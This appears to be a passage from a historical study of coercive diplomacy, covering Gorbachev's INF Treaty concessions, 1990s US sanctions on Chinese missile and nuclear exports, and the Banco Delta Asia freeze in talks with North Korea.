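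Soviet military spending does not appear to have risen sharply during the American buildup, though Soviet budgets were secret and outside estimates are rough. This is evidence against the argument, made by some admirers of the buildup, that it forced Moscow into a spending race it could not afford. By 1982 the CIA had concluded that growth in Soviet military spending had peaked in the mid-1970s and was unlikely to pick up soon. Dobrynin recalled that SDI caused "only an acceptable small rise in defense spending" (quoted in Leffler 2018, *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*). Soviet designers came up with some 200 ways to counter SDI and narrowed them to about 30, which they expected to cost a tenth as much as the American program.

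The best evidence that the buildup pushed the Soviet Union toward arms control is what Gorbachev told his colleagues before Reykjavik. If the Soviet Union failed to head off the next round of the arms race, he said, it "will be pulled into an arms race that is beyond our capabilities". He expected Japan and West Germany to add their strength to the American side, and he thought the pressure on the Soviet economy would be "unbelievable". Because these remarks were recorded at the time, they deserve more weight than his aide Anatoly Chernyaev's later claim that American rhetoric and rearmament had played perhaps "no role whatsoever". Chernyaev had helped design the new policy and would naturally prefer to think that nobody had forced it on Moscow.

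But Gorbachev was also trying to win support for concessions, and a frightening forecast helped his case. The British political scientist Archie Brown, whom Zubok cites, thinks that by then SDI mattered to Gorbachev less as a threat than as an argument for changing policy. The race Gorbachev warned about had also not yet started. After the summit failed, he assured the military that "we should not touch our allocations for defense", which suggests he did not think the budget was near collapse. Fear of a future race probably made him more eager for agreements, but the buildup up to that point does not seem to have forced him into anything.

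### Missile defense as leverage

SDI might have been a powerful bargaining chip, but Reagan refused to consider trading it. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, hoped to exchange it for cuts in Soviet missiles, and Gorbachev spent more than a year trying to make that trade. Reagan hated nuclear weapons, thought it immoral to leave Americans with no defense against them, and believed that SDI would eventually make them useless.

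Reagan offered instead to share SDI technology with Moscow, so that both countries could defend themselves and then disarm. His officials were horrified. Frank Carlucci, a later national security adviser, eventually told him to stop making the offer because Gorbachev did not believe it. "I guess you are right," Reagan replied. So Gorbachev saw SDI as a threat that no concession would remove. It worked much like denial, though Reagan meant it as a step toward disarmament.

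As a result, SDI delayed the treaty. Without the link to SDI, the two sides could probably have reached a deal on intermediate-range missiles at Reykjavik. Fischer blames both leaders. Gorbachev made every agreement depend on the one issue where Reagan would not compromise. Reagan rejected a limit that would have barely constrained the program, since SDI was likely to remain in the laboratory for about twenty years anyway. Shultz later said that agreeing to it would have been like giving Gorbachev "the sleeves from our vest".

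Four months after Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered the missile treaty without requiring any limits on SDI. Reagan had not changed the program, but Gorbachev had become less afraid of it. The physicists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev doubted that it could work, and other experts advised that cheap countermeasures could overwhelm it if it did. In February 1987 Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist whom Gorbachev had just released from exile, urged him to stop letting SDI block arms cuts. Some Soviet officials suspected that SDI was partly a trick to make them waste money. They were partly right, as the Pentagon confirmed in 1993 that it had run a program to mislead Moscow about the research.

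Gorbachev would not sign the treaty until he feared SDI less, so it is hard to credit the treaty to the program. SDI still deserves some credit for the return to talks in 1985. Leffler doubts that SDI was decisive but admits that many Soviet officials and officers have said it was. Their remarks, however, mostly concern the end of the Cold War as a whole and don't explain why Gorbachev made a separate deal on missiles in Europe.

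### Why Gorbachev moved in 1987

On February 25, 1987, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a long memorandum in favor of untying the package. The memorandum was mostly about American politics. Reagan had two years left, his party's right wing was strong, and the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened him. (His officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua.) Yakovlev argued that if Gorbachev wanted any treaty with Reagan, he needed to make a bold new offer at once. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear tests, which would look bad in Europe, and that a new offer would soften the reaction. The Politburo approved the change the next day, and every member who spoke supported it.

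So Gorbachev made his most important concession to a president he considered weak, the reverse of what a simple theory of pressure would predict. Reagan needed a success as well. In December 1986 he had written in his diary that 60 percent of people did not think he was telling the truth about the scandal. Gorbachev's larger aim was a second treaty, before Reagan left office, that would halve both sides' long-range nuclear forces, and he hoped a quick INF deal would clear the way.

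Leffler credits Reagan more for reassuring Gorbachev than for intimidating him. In this account, Reagan's evident sincerity about abolishing nuclear weapons convinced Gorbachev that he could disarm without inviting an attack. Chernyaev thought the turning point came in the last minutes at Reykjavik, when Reagan pleaded with Gorbachev to allow tests of SDI "as a favor to me". Gorbachev refused but, according to Chernyaev, came away believing that things would "work out" between them. Reagan's record as an anticommunist also made his promises more credible, because Gorbachev believed that the American public would accept any deal Reagan made. The Senate later approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5.

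Outsiders also helped reassure Gorbachev. In July 1986 the French president, François Mitterrand, told him that most American politicians wanted negotiations. Richard Nixon admitted to Gorbachev that some of Reagan's officials hoped to isolate the Soviet Union until it collapsed, but said that Reagan no longer shared that hope. Nixon's frankness about the hard-liners probably made his assurance about Reagan easier to believe.

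Gorbachev's trust in Reagan still had limits. After Reykjavik he told the Politburo that Reagan "appears to be a liar" and could not control "his gang". In April 1987 he described his talks with Shultz as "good but empty", and in October he complained that the Americans wanted to "squeeze as much as possible out of us". He had some grounds for complaint. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a study of the parallel talks on long-range weapons, argues that American negotiators sought a military advantage throughout the 1980s and used the language of stability to justify it. It finds that the treaty signed in 1991 cut the Soviet missiles that most worried Washington but left the most advanced American weapons relatively free of limits. Reagan seems to have persuaded Gorbachev that the United States would not attack, and this was enough for him to accept unequal cuts even though he remained unconvinced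 that it would bargain generously.

Zubok puts more weight on Gorbachev's own ideas, which his circle called "new thinking". Gorbachev had little experience of nuclear weapons before he took power and found them morally repugnant. During one simulated attack he refused to order retaliation "even for training purposes". The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986 made the danger vivid to other Soviet leaders too, and they then allowed the press to debate nuclear risks seriously for the first time.

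Some of these ideas came from abroad. Zubok quotes Matthew Evangelista's conclusion that disarmament activists deserve credit for suggesting the Soviet test moratorium, and especially for its continuation after Washington refused to join. Zubok also agrees with the historian Lawrence Wittner that the worldwide antinuclear movement influenced both Gorbachev and the Reagan administration, though he considers Gorbachev's reform agenda at least as important. The same movement had tried to stop the Pershing deployments. The West would have lost its bargaining chip if the movement had succeeded, but the movement also helped make Gorbachev willing to make a deal.

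Economic decline gave Gorbachev a practical reason to agree with the activists. He wanted to move money and talent from the military to the civilian economy, and Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the country's isolation made the rivalry ever more expensive. But the economy had also been stagnating under Andropov and Chernenko, who did not react this way. The treaty saved little money because it covered only a small part of the arsenal and some of the missiles were expensive to destroy. Zubok dates serious budget trouble to the end of 1988, a year after the signing. Decline therefore helps explain why Gorbachev wanted a calmer relationship with the West, but not why he made this particular deal when he did.

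The change of leader explains the timing better. Between November 1982 and March 1985, three general secretaries died, as did Dmitry Ustinov, who had been defense minister when the SS-20s went into service. Gorbachev then overrode the military, most clearly over the SS-23, or Oka, a new missile that his generals prized. They had tested it to only 400 kilometers, below the treaty's lower limit, though according to internal papers a modified version could reach up to 600. In April 1987 Shultz told Gorbachev that the United States would have to deploy similar missiles in Europe if the Oka stayed, and Gorbachev gave it up.

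The threat of new American missiles may have helped bring about the concession, but Gorbachev also had to get around his high command. He and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, kept Akhromeev out of the meeting until they had made it. The defense minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". On May 28, an amateur pilot from West Germany flew a small plane through Soviet air defenses and landed by Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov, and more than 150 officers lost their posts. Brezhnev or Andropov, facing the same American missiles, would hardly have purged the army to get rid of a weapon it had just acquired.

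### Three decades of restraint

Both countries destroyed their missiles on schedule, although the Soviet Union was collapsing by the time they finished. The treaty on long-range weapons that Gorbachev had wanted followed in July 1991, two and a half years after Reagan left office. Russia inherited the Soviet obligations, and the inspections ended in 2001. The original pressure was absent for most of this period because the Pershing IIs were gone. The two governments did not build more such missiles because they saw little use for them in a Europe that was no longer divided.

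That began to change in the 2000s. In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty by developing a new medium-range missile, and in 2017 Russia began to deploy it, according to Kieninger. Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended on August 2, 2019. Gassert and colleagues suggest that China was part of the reason. The treaty had never covered Chinese missiles, a gap that seemed minor in 1987, and both Washington and Moscow came to feel that it constrained them against a rising rival. The restraint had lasted about thirty years, roughly twenty-five of them after the Soviet Union collapsed.

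## American sanctions on Chinese missile and nuclear exports, 1991–2000

In March 1988, three months after Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, American officials discovered that China had secretly sold about 30 missiles of that kind to Saudi Arabia. For the next twelve years, Washington tried to stop China from selling missiles and nuclear equipment to countries that might use them to build or deliver nuclear weapons. This is the only earlier case in which the United States pressed China itself for restraint on weapons. Washington asked for less than it did in the Soviet cases, since China could keep its whole arsenal and had to give up only some foreign customers.

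In early 1991 China belonged to neither of the two agreements that set the standards for missile and nuclear exports. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), begun in 1987, is a voluntary arrangement whose members restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers, and of the technology for making them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons, and the five recognized nuclear powers promise not to help them do so.

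*Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002), a thesis by a China specialist who interviewed officials in both capitals, is the fullest account of the dispute. Medeiros argues that American policy played a "significant and enduring role" in changing China's exports. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary, he kept that judgment in *Reluctant Restraint*, the book that grew out of the thesis.

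### The M-11 and the first missile pledge

Chinese companies sold missiles mainly for money. In the 1980s Deng Xiaoping's government bought fewer weapons and told arms factories to earn their own income. One group of engineers designed a missile with a 600-kilometer range purely for export and called it the M-9, with the M taken from the English word "missile". Syria made a down payment on it. Pakistan wanted a shorter-range missile in the same series, the M-11, and in 1990 American intelligence detected the delivery of a training missile and a launcher.

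Washington demanded that China follow the MTCR. Chinese officials replied that the M-11 was exempt because its published range was 290 kilometers. But that range was for an 800-kilogram load, and with 500 kilograms the missile could fly well past the MTCR's 300-kilometer threshold.

In May 1991 George H. W. Bush announced sanctions barring two Chinese companies involved in the Pakistani deal from buying American missile-related goods for two years. He also blocked sales of high-performance computers to China and new licenses to launch American-made satellites on Chinese rockets. The launch ban was well aimed, because Reagan had opened that business to China in 1988 partly to give its rocket makers a better source of income than missiles. Each launch earned them $15 million to $30 million, and most of their customers were American. Bush did not restrict the much larger trade in ordinary goods,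 and he renewed normal tariff rates for Chinese goods the same week.

An American envoy offered in June to drop the sanctions if China accepted the MTCR's limits. Beijing refused, but gave way in November, when Secretary of State James Baker made the first public visit by a senior American official since the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. Baker announced that China "intended to adhere" to the MTCR's guidelines and that these covered both the M-9 and the M-11. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that China "may consider observing" them. Washington kept the sanctions in place until it had the promise in writing, and Bush had to ask Premier Li Peng for the letter in person. It arrived in February 1992, and the sanctions ended that month.

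Medeiros thinks the sanctions were critical, because American officials made clear that only a public pledge would end them. But Baker's visit was also an inducement. Deng was trying to restart his economic reforms and end China's isolation. According to the Chinese scholar Wang Jisi, some in Beijing were warning that the West, having beaten the Soviet Union, would turn on China next. A deal with Baker helped Deng show that engagement worked. The sanctions had been in force for five months without result before the visit, so they probably would not have been enough alone.

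### Fighters for Taiwan, missiles for Pakistan

China canceled the Syrian sale and for most of 1992 seemed to have suspended the Pakistani one. In September, Bush, who was trailing Bill Clinton in the presidential race, approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. The deal was worth $5.8 billion and saved about 6,000 jobs in Texas. In a 1982 communiqué, the United States had promised that its arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed recent levels in quality or quantity and would gradually shrink.

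That November, China shipped 34 M-11s to Pakistan, according to later testimony by Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center. Medeiros thinks this was probably retaliation for the F-16s. The timing fits, but Pakistan was an old partner with a contract already signed, and the missiles were likely ready to ship. Baker later acknowledged that the 1991 pledge probably did not cover the M-11.

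From then on, Chinese negotiators linked their missile exports to American arms sales to Taiwan. They described those sales as a kind of proliferation, and some argued that if Washington read its 1982 promise loosely, Beijing could do the same with its missile promise. American trade pressure was meant to curb Chinese exports, but China was now using them as leverage over American policy on Taiwan.

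Clinton imposed new sanctions in August 1993, barring ten Chinese companies and agencies from buying certain advanced goods. The State Department found enough evidence to conclude only that China had sent missile components, while the CIA believed it had sent whole missiles. China denied everything and threatened to "reconsider its commitment to the MTCR". China's attitude also hardened because of another dispute that summer, in which American ships and aircraft shadowed a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, on suspicion that it was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. A joint inspection found none, but the United States never apologized.

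In the fall, the Clinton administration twice offered to waive the sanctions for a firmer pledge, but China refused even to hold talks. Clinton then approved the sale of a supercomputer and exempted commercial communications satellites from the missile sanctions, which let two satellites go to China. Talks resumed in January 1994 but moved quickly only after June, when Clinton stopped making China's normal tariffs depend on its human rights record. Medeiros infers that Chinese leaders were willing to bargain over missiles once they no longer thought Washington was threatening their hold on power.

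In a joint statement that October, China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying a 500-kilogram payload 300 kilometers, whatever their advertised range. This promise closed the M-11 loophole, and the United States lifted the sanctions.

China stopped exporting complete missiles of this class, but its companies kept selling the means to make them. They helped Pakistan build a factory for its own version of the M-11, and the factory was arguably worth more to Pakistan than the 34 missiles. In 1995 Chinese officials said for the first time that their promise did not include the MTCR's annex, the list of controlled parts and technologies. Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, notes that a 1996 State Department fact sheet stated that China's commitment did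 cover the annex. But according to a Senate report four years later, the department had told Congress that it did not.

### Ring magnets

In late 1995 a branch of China's state nuclear company sold Pakistan 5,000 ring magnets, custom-made for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. They went to a laboratory at Kahuta that international inspectors could not visit and that was Pakistan's main source of uranium for bombs. China had joined the NPT in 1992, but the magnets were not on any international list of restricted nuclear goods.

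A 1994 American law required sanctions on any country that had "wilfully aided or abetted" such a program. The harshest sanction would have canceled $10 billion in Export-Import Bank loan guarantees for American companies doing business in China. For about three months in early 1996, the State Department acted as if sanctions were already in effect, and no loans for projects in China went through.

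On May 11, China declared that it "does not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities", meaning those without international inspections. The public statement didn't mention magnets, but the State Department said Chinese officials had assured it that the pledge covered them. Washington concluded that it had no evidence China's central government had knowingly approved the sale, and imposed no sanctions. The finding was plausible, though also convenient for both sides, because Chinese diplomats said privately that they had not known about the deal, and the nuclear company was both exporter and regulator. The embarrassment persuaded officials in Beijing that their unpublished export rules were too weak.

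The pledge narrowed China's help to Pakistan without clearly ending it. Kan reports that American intelligence agencies still called China the "principal supplier" to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program in the second half of 1996. In 2003, the agencies could not rule out contacts between Chinese organizations and that program.

### Iran and the opening of nuclear trade

On Iran, Washington went further and asked China to give up nuclear trade that the NPT allowed. Iran was a member of the treaty and accepted inspections. The Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, said in 1995 that no international law or agreement prohibited peaceful nuclear cooperation with Iran. American officials believed that Iran wanted a bomb and would learn from any nuclear work.

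China had already made some concessions. In 1992 it dropped the sale of a research reactor shortly before a close vote in Congress on tariffs on Chinese goods. In 1995 it suspended the sale of two power reactors, some months after the United States shared intelligence on Iran's nuclear smuggling.

The main inducement was a nuclear trade agreement the two governments had signed in 1985. It had never taken effect because no president had been willing to give Congress the required assurances about Chinese exports. To bring it into force, Clinton's officials required China to stop helping Pakistan's uninspected facilities and bomb program, adopt proper export controls, join an international export control group, and end nuclear cooperation with Iran. China published nuclear export regulations in September 1997 and joined the Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear suppliers, in October. At a summit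 in Washington later that month, it promised in writing to start no new nuclear projects with Iran. It would finish two minor existing projects and cancel the power reactors and a plant to prepare uranium for enrichment. It also agreed to stop selling Iran antiship cruise missiles, which the MTCR did not restrict.

The nuclear promise held better than any other of the decade. The CIA's regular reports confirmed through 2001 that China was keeping it.

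Medeiros, drawing on interviews with Chinese diplomats, concludes that President Jiang Zemin made the concession because he wanted a successful state visit, the first by a Chinese leader in twelve years, and a new standing for China as Washington's partner. Clinton also assured Jiang privately that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan, and he said so publicly in China the next year. Access to American reactors does not explain the concession. By 1997 China was scaling back its nuclear power plans and had bought reactors from France, Canada and Russia. Four years after Congress let the agreement take effect in 1998, China had not bought any from the United States. The Chinese military and arms industry thought Jiang had conceded too much for what he got in return.

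### The pledge of November 2000

Missile exports remained harder to resolve. In 1998 American officials offered to support China's entry into the MTCR, allow more satellite launches and permanently waive the Tiananmen sanctions on those launches. China refused. Medeiros argues that the officials misjudged the problem, since money could not settle what had become a dispute over Taiwan. That June, China still promised to prevent exports that could help India or Pakistan build nuclear-capable ballistic missiles. But it broke off arms control talks in May 1999, after NATO aircraft accidentally bombed its embassy in Belgrade.

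On November 21, 2000, China said it had no intention of helping any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and promised to publish missile export controls "as soon as possible". In return, the State Department waived the sanctions that American law required for earlier Chinese help to missile programs in Pakistan and Iran. It also said it would resume licensing satellite launches.

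The United States imposed missile sanctions again in 2001. In August 2002, two months before another presidential summit, China published its missile export rules, with a control list modeled on the MTCR's. It applied to join the regime in 2004, but the members did not admit it. Chinese sales of missile technology continued. According to Kan, the Obama administration imposed proliferation sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals 18 times between 2009 and the start of 2015.

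| Pledge | Withheld or threatened | Offered or restored | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–92, missiles | Missile-related goods, fast computers, satellite launches | An end to the sanctions, high-level meetings | China canceled the Syrian sale but sent M-11s to Pakistan |
| 1994, missiles | Advanced goods for ten companies and agencies | A supercomputer, two satellites, an end to the sanctions | No more complete missiles, but parts and a factory for Pakistan |
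| 1996, uninspected nuclear sites | Export-Import Bank loans | No sanctions | Less help to Pakistan, but disputed contacts continued |
| 1997, Iran's nuclear program | Civil nuclear trade | Civil nuclear trade, a state visit, assurances on Taiwan | Kept, by the CIA's account through 2001 |
| 2000, missile technology | Sanctions required by law, satellite launches | A waiver and new launch licenses | Export rules in 2002, but companies' sales continued |

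### Why China gave ground

Medeiros argues that the United States influenced these changes because few others sought them. No other country imposed sanctions on China over missile exports. Britain and France made nuclear trade depend on Chinese restraint in the 1980s but did not press the issue in the 1990s. Israel may have helped stop the Syrian sale, though the evidence is thin. Within China, hardly anyone favored limits on missile exports. The promise on Iran also went beyond what the NPT required. China probably would not have made these pledges if Washington had not asked.

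Joining the NPT was different, as he acknowledges. Chinese officials had been debating it since about 1988, as more developing countries joined and the superpowers began to disarm. France announced in June 1991 that it would sign, which would have left China the only declared nuclear power outside the treaty. China announced its own decision to join that August, during a visit by the prime minister of Japan, which provided about 70 percent of China's development aid. China's leaders wanted to be respectable again after Tiananmen.

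China's concern for its standing also helps explain why it kept its nuclear promises better than its missile ones. By the mid-1990s Chinese officials accepted that spreading nuclear weapons was wrong and could harm China. But they saw the MTCR as a club of mostly Western countries that had written its rules without them. Hua Di, a former Chinese missile engineer, complained that it restricted missiles, where China had a competitive product to sell, but not strike aircraft, which the United States had to sell.

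China's growing expertise in arms control affected whether it could keep its commitments. In the 1980s the nuclear industry ran its own exports, and the Foreign Ministry had no formal say. The ministry did not have a dedicated arms control department until 1997. Contacts with American officials and scholars helped train the specialists who wrote and applied the new rules. The Chinese political scientist Hu Weixing also gives the nuclear industry some credit, because it wanted foreign reactor technology and needed a better reputation to get it. But Medeiros points out that the industry kept seeking business with Iran and Pakistan. Specialists did not always favor restraint either. The Foreign Ministry's arms control experts opposed the 1998 pledge on South Asia because China was not ready to join the MTCR.

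Bargaining over Taiwan explains much of the timing of both the breaches and the concessions. In 1998 the two governments discussed an explicit trade in which the United States would withhold its most advanced missile defenses from Taiwan and China would end missile cooperation with Iran. The talks failed because China wanted a ban on all missile defense cooperation with Taiwan. Medeiros (2001) described missile defense as the central security dispute between the two countries. But Taiwan was also a useful excuse. Chinese officials seldom linked missile exports to Taiwan in print, and companies that profited from the exports had good reason to welcome a patriotic argument for them.

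### A partial success, and a different China

American pressure did little to start talks and sometimes stopped them, as in late 1993, but it was much more effective at producing agreements. The demands were narrow, and China could meet them without weakening its own defenses. The penalties hit the industries that made the exports, and the president could lift most of the penalties without Congress. The United States usually granted relief soon after China made a pledge, so China could be more confident of receiving it than the Soviet Union could under the Jackson–Vanik amendment.

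Whether American pressure produced lasting restraint is less clear. China gave up whole categories of exports, including complete MTCR-class missiles and new nuclear projects in Iran. But Pakistan got its missile factory, and after each Chinese pledge on missiles, the United States had to renegotiate what the pledge meant. American officials made this worse by overselling vague promises at home. It seems fair to credit the pressure with slowing and narrowing the trade, and with ending parts of it.

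China was also much easier to press then. In 1990 it produced 3.2 percent of the world's output, adjusted for differences in prices, and the United States produced 20 percent. By 2021 China's share was 19 percent and the American share was 16 percent, according to *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter 2023). The goods that Washington withheld are also much less attractive now. Of 33 foreign-built power reactors begun worldwide since 2000, American companies supplied four, while China and Russia supplied 19. China can also help other targets of American pressure withstand it. In 2022 it bought more Iranian oil than it had in 2017, before the United States restored its sanctions on Iran.

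## The Banco Delta Asia sanctions and the 2007 agreement with North Korea

The United States could press China in the 1990s by withholding computers and satellite launches, but it had almost no trade with North Korea to withhold. In September 2005 it found another kind of leverage when it accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in the Chinese territory of Macau, of laundering North Korean money. Banks in many countries then dropped their North Korean customers. Over the next seventeen months North Korea boycotted disarmament talks, tested a nuclear device and agreed to shut down the reactor that made its plutonium. American officials and outside experts disagree about how much the bank case caused these events.

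### How a proposed rule isolated a country

Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Section 311 of the act lets the Treasury name a foreign bank a "primary money laundering concern" and order American banks to close its correspondent accounts. Banks hold correspondent accounts at other banks to make payments abroad, and a bank with none in the United States has great difficulty moving dollars.

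On September 15, 2005, the U.S. Treasury applied Section 311 to Banco Delta Asia, which had eight branches, including one in a casino. *Treasury Designates Banco Delta Asia as Primary Money Laundering Concern* alleged that senior bank officials had accepted counterfeit dollars from North Korea and agreed to circulate them.

The Treasury had only proposed to cut the bank off, and the ban did not become final until March 2007, but other banks and depositors acted well before then. The day after the proposal, Hong Kong's banking regulator alerted every bank it supervised (HKMA, *Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act*, 2005). Customers of Banco Delta Asia withdrew $133 million, almost a third of its deposits, according to Tracey's *Using the Patriot Act to Turn North Korea's Dirty Money*. Macau's authorities replaced the bank's managers and froze about $25 million in accounts they linked to North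 Korea. By April 2006, at least two dozen financial institutions had limited or ended their North Korean business, according to NCNK, an American group that follows the country.

No government had ordered most of these banks to act. Juan Zarate, who had helped run the Treasury's campaign against illicit finance, points out in *Secondary Sanctions Against Chinese Institutions* (2017) that banks, including Chinese ones, decided North Korean customers were not worth the risk to their own standing. The measure worked much like a secondary sanction on every bank that dealt with North Korea, although the Treasury had named only one.

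David Asher, who coordinated the State Department's campaign against North Korean crime until July 2005, gives two reasons in *The Impact of U.S. Policy on North Korean Illicit Activities* (2007) why freezing only $25 million did so much damage. Macau had been a hub for North Korea's weapons sales and for the personal fortune of its leader, Kim Jong Il, and the loss of accounts elsewhere mattered far more than the frozen money. North Korea's chief negotiator, Kim Kye-gwan, compared the flow of money to blood, saying that the heart stops if it clogs. A Japanese delegate who heard him thought North Korea had exposed "its true weakness" for the first time.

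### From the joint statement to the nuclear test

China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States had been negotiating with North Korea since August 2003 in the Six-Party Talks. A 1994 agreement had frozen plutonium production at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex, but it broke down after American officials accused the North of secretly enriching uranium.

On September 19, 2005, four days after the Treasury's announcement, the six governments issued a joint statement. North Korea committed to abandoning "all nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programs", and the United States affirmed that it had no intention of attacking. The parties would proceed step by step, "commitment for commitment, action for action". The bank case seems unlikely to have gotten North Korea to sign, because other banks had barely begun to react, though Asher notes that some people credit it with doing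 so.

Within a day, the statement was also in trouble over nuclear reactors. North Korea wanted the civilian power reactors that the 1994 agreement had promised, but the statement committed the parties only to discuss them "at an appropriate time". On September 20 Pyongyang said it would not dismantle its weapons before it got the reactors. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, said the United States could discuss them once North Korea had disarmed. The bank case was therefore not solely responsible for the statement's collapse, but it became North Korea's overriding grievance. At the next round of talks, in November, the North Korean delegation talked almost entirely about the frozen money, and then it stayed away for 13 months.

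During the boycott, North Korea twice suggested ways to end it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear and Missile Diplomacy, 1985-2022*. In March 2006 it proposed a joint committee of experts on counterfeiting and money laundering. In April Kim Kye-gwan told reporters that North Korea would return to the talks if Washington freed the $25 million. Otherwise, he said, "we can make more deterrents."

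That July North Korea launched seven missiles, including a long-range one that failed in less than a minute. On October 9 it tested a nuclear device for the first time. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days later, with China's support.

### Who changed position

Zarate told the Senate that the financial pressure became "the primary leverage" for getting North Korea back to the talks, and that the United States then let it lapse. Asher (2011) argues in *Financial Hardball* that Washington had Kim Jong Il's finances "in a vice" in 2005 and 2006 and could have forced him to choose between his weapons and his hold on power.

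By contrast, Sigal (2007), a specialist on nuclear diplomacy with North Korea, argues in *Turnabout is Fair Play* that the financial measures provoked the boycott and the tests, and that the nuclear test then made George W. Bush negotiate. Wit (2007), in *Enhancing U.S. Engagement with North Korea*, also saw the 2006 stalemate as a sign that American policy was failing.

The order of events supports Sigal's account of what restarted the talks. The financial pressure had been in force for a year without bringing North Korea back to the talks. On October 31, three weeks after the test, the American negotiator, Christopher Hill, met Kim Kye-gwan in Beijing and promised to find a way to "address these financial measures". North Korea then announced that it would return.

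The December round failed because North Korea would not discuss disarmament until it had its money, while the United States insisted on keeping the two subjects separate. On the way home, North Korean officials ran into Victor Cha of Bush's National Security Council at the Beijing airport and asked for direct talks somewhere else. Jensen (2010), in *The "Teeth of Diplomacy,"* recounts that Cha took the request to Washington and argued that such talks would test whether North Korea was serious, and Bush agreed.

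Hill and Kim met in Berlin from January 16 to 18, 2007, and signed a memorandum. North Korea would shut down Yongbyon within 60 days, and the United States would settle the financial dispute within 30. Under the Six-Party agreement of February 13, North Korea would get 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil for the shutdown and another 950,000 tons, or equivalent aid, for disabling its nuclear facilities and declaring all its nuclear programs. The agreement did not mention the bank, but everyone involved understood the link, which Jensen calls "explicit though unstated".

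| Issue | United States, October 2006 to February 2007 | North Korea, October 2006 to February 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct talks | Had refused them outside the Six-Party Talks, then held them in Berlin | Had always wanted them |
| The frozen money | Had called it a separate legal matter, then promised to settle it | Had demanded it before returning to talks, then returned on a promise but still demanded it before shutting the reactor |
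| Yongbyon | Had proposed a freeze leading to dismantlement in 2004, then accepted a shutdown as the first step | Had offered a freeze in return for rewards in 2004, then agreed to one |

The United States changed its position more than North Korea did. North Korea's clearest concession was to return to the talks before it had the frozen money, and the new UN sanctions and pressure from China may explain that better than a freeze it had already endured for a year. Jensen attributes the American shift partly to the war in Iraq and changes of personnel. NIDS, a Japanese defense research institute, notes that the main advocates of Bush's original policy were leaving when Hill finally got permission for real bilateral talks. The nuclear test best explains the timing of the American shift.

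But the freeze did give Washington something to trade. The Japan Times' *Hope for six party talks lives* (2007) remarked that North Korea had been "bribed with $25 million of their own frozen assets". The United States gave up very little by returning the money, and North Korea would not shut its reactor without it. Zarate is therefore right that the pressure created leverage. Yet Washington used part of that leverage to end a boycott that the pressure had caused, and by then North Korea had tested a nuclear device.

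It is harder to say whether the freeze caused the tests. North Korea's foreign ministry blamed the nuclear test on American threats and "sanctions and pressure". But months before the bank case, Pyongyang had announced that it had nuclear weapons (in February 2005) and that its moratorium on long-range missile tests no longer bound it (in March), and Washington had warned its allies that a nuclear test might be coming (in April). Most of the growth in North Korea's plutonium stock probably had nothing to do with the bank. Sigal points out that the stock grew from enough for one or two bombs in 2001 to enough for seven to nine, but by North Korea's own account it had removed two full loads of spent fuel from the reactor by May 2005.

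Asher's claim that more pressure would have worked cannot be disproved, because nobody tried it at the time. But China could have limited the damage. Zarate himself describes China as North Korea's economic lifeline and says its main interest was to keep the government from collapsing. Asher also says the United States had plans to bring "decisive forces of change" against Kim, without firing a shot, if he did not respond well. If Kim suspected this, he would have had little reason to give up his weapons. Sigal thinks the bank case "looked a lot like regime change" to Pyongyang's leaders.

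### A penalty for money laundering as leverage on weapons

Congress wrote Section 311 to keep illicit money out of American banks. Tracey reviewed the debates that led to it and found nobody who had suggested using it to bargain over nuclear weapons. When the Treasury uses it as intended, the target has a clear way to get the designation lifted. The Treasury named Ukraine a money-laundering concern in 2002, for example, and withdrew the finding in April 2003 after Ukraine tightened its laws.

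Washington gave North Korea no such clear terms. It said at first that the case had nothing to do with the nuclear talks, which implied that disarming would not end it. But when North Korea offered to discuss counterfeiting directly, Hill's superiors kept him from pursuing the offer, according to Sigal. The demands were entangled, as they were in the sanctions on South Africa.

Even Asher, who coordinated the campaign, described its purpose in different ways. In 2007 he told Congress that the officials had wanted to enforce the law "for its own sake" and that the campaign might also help diplomacy. In 2011 he said that it was meant to press Kim Jong Il to back away from his nuclear program.

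The timing of the announcement, in the middle of a round of talks, remains unexplained. Tracey suggests three possibilities: some officials wanted to sabotage the talks, the agencies failed to coordinate, or they did coordinate but underestimated how strongly other banks would react. Asher says the planners had foreseen the effects, which counts against the third possibility. But he left the State Department two months before the announcement, so he is a better witness to the planning than to the final decision.

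The United States then weakened its original case by trading the money for a reactor shutdown. North Korea got back all $25 million, including any profits from crime, without showing that it had stopped counterfeiting. Asher thought the United States could have offered $250 million in development aid but should never have returned "dirty money". Klingner (2007), in *Banking Transfer Plays to North Korean Demands*, complained that linking the two issues had needlessly undermined American diplomacy.

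The bank fared worse than North Korea. Its owner, Stanley Au, petitioned the Treasury to lift the ban after what he called almost nineteen months of strenuous efforts to meet American concerns. The Treasury did not repeal it until August 2020, as Visual Compliance's *Repeal of Special Measure Involving Banco Delta Asia* (2020) records.

### Four months to return $25 million

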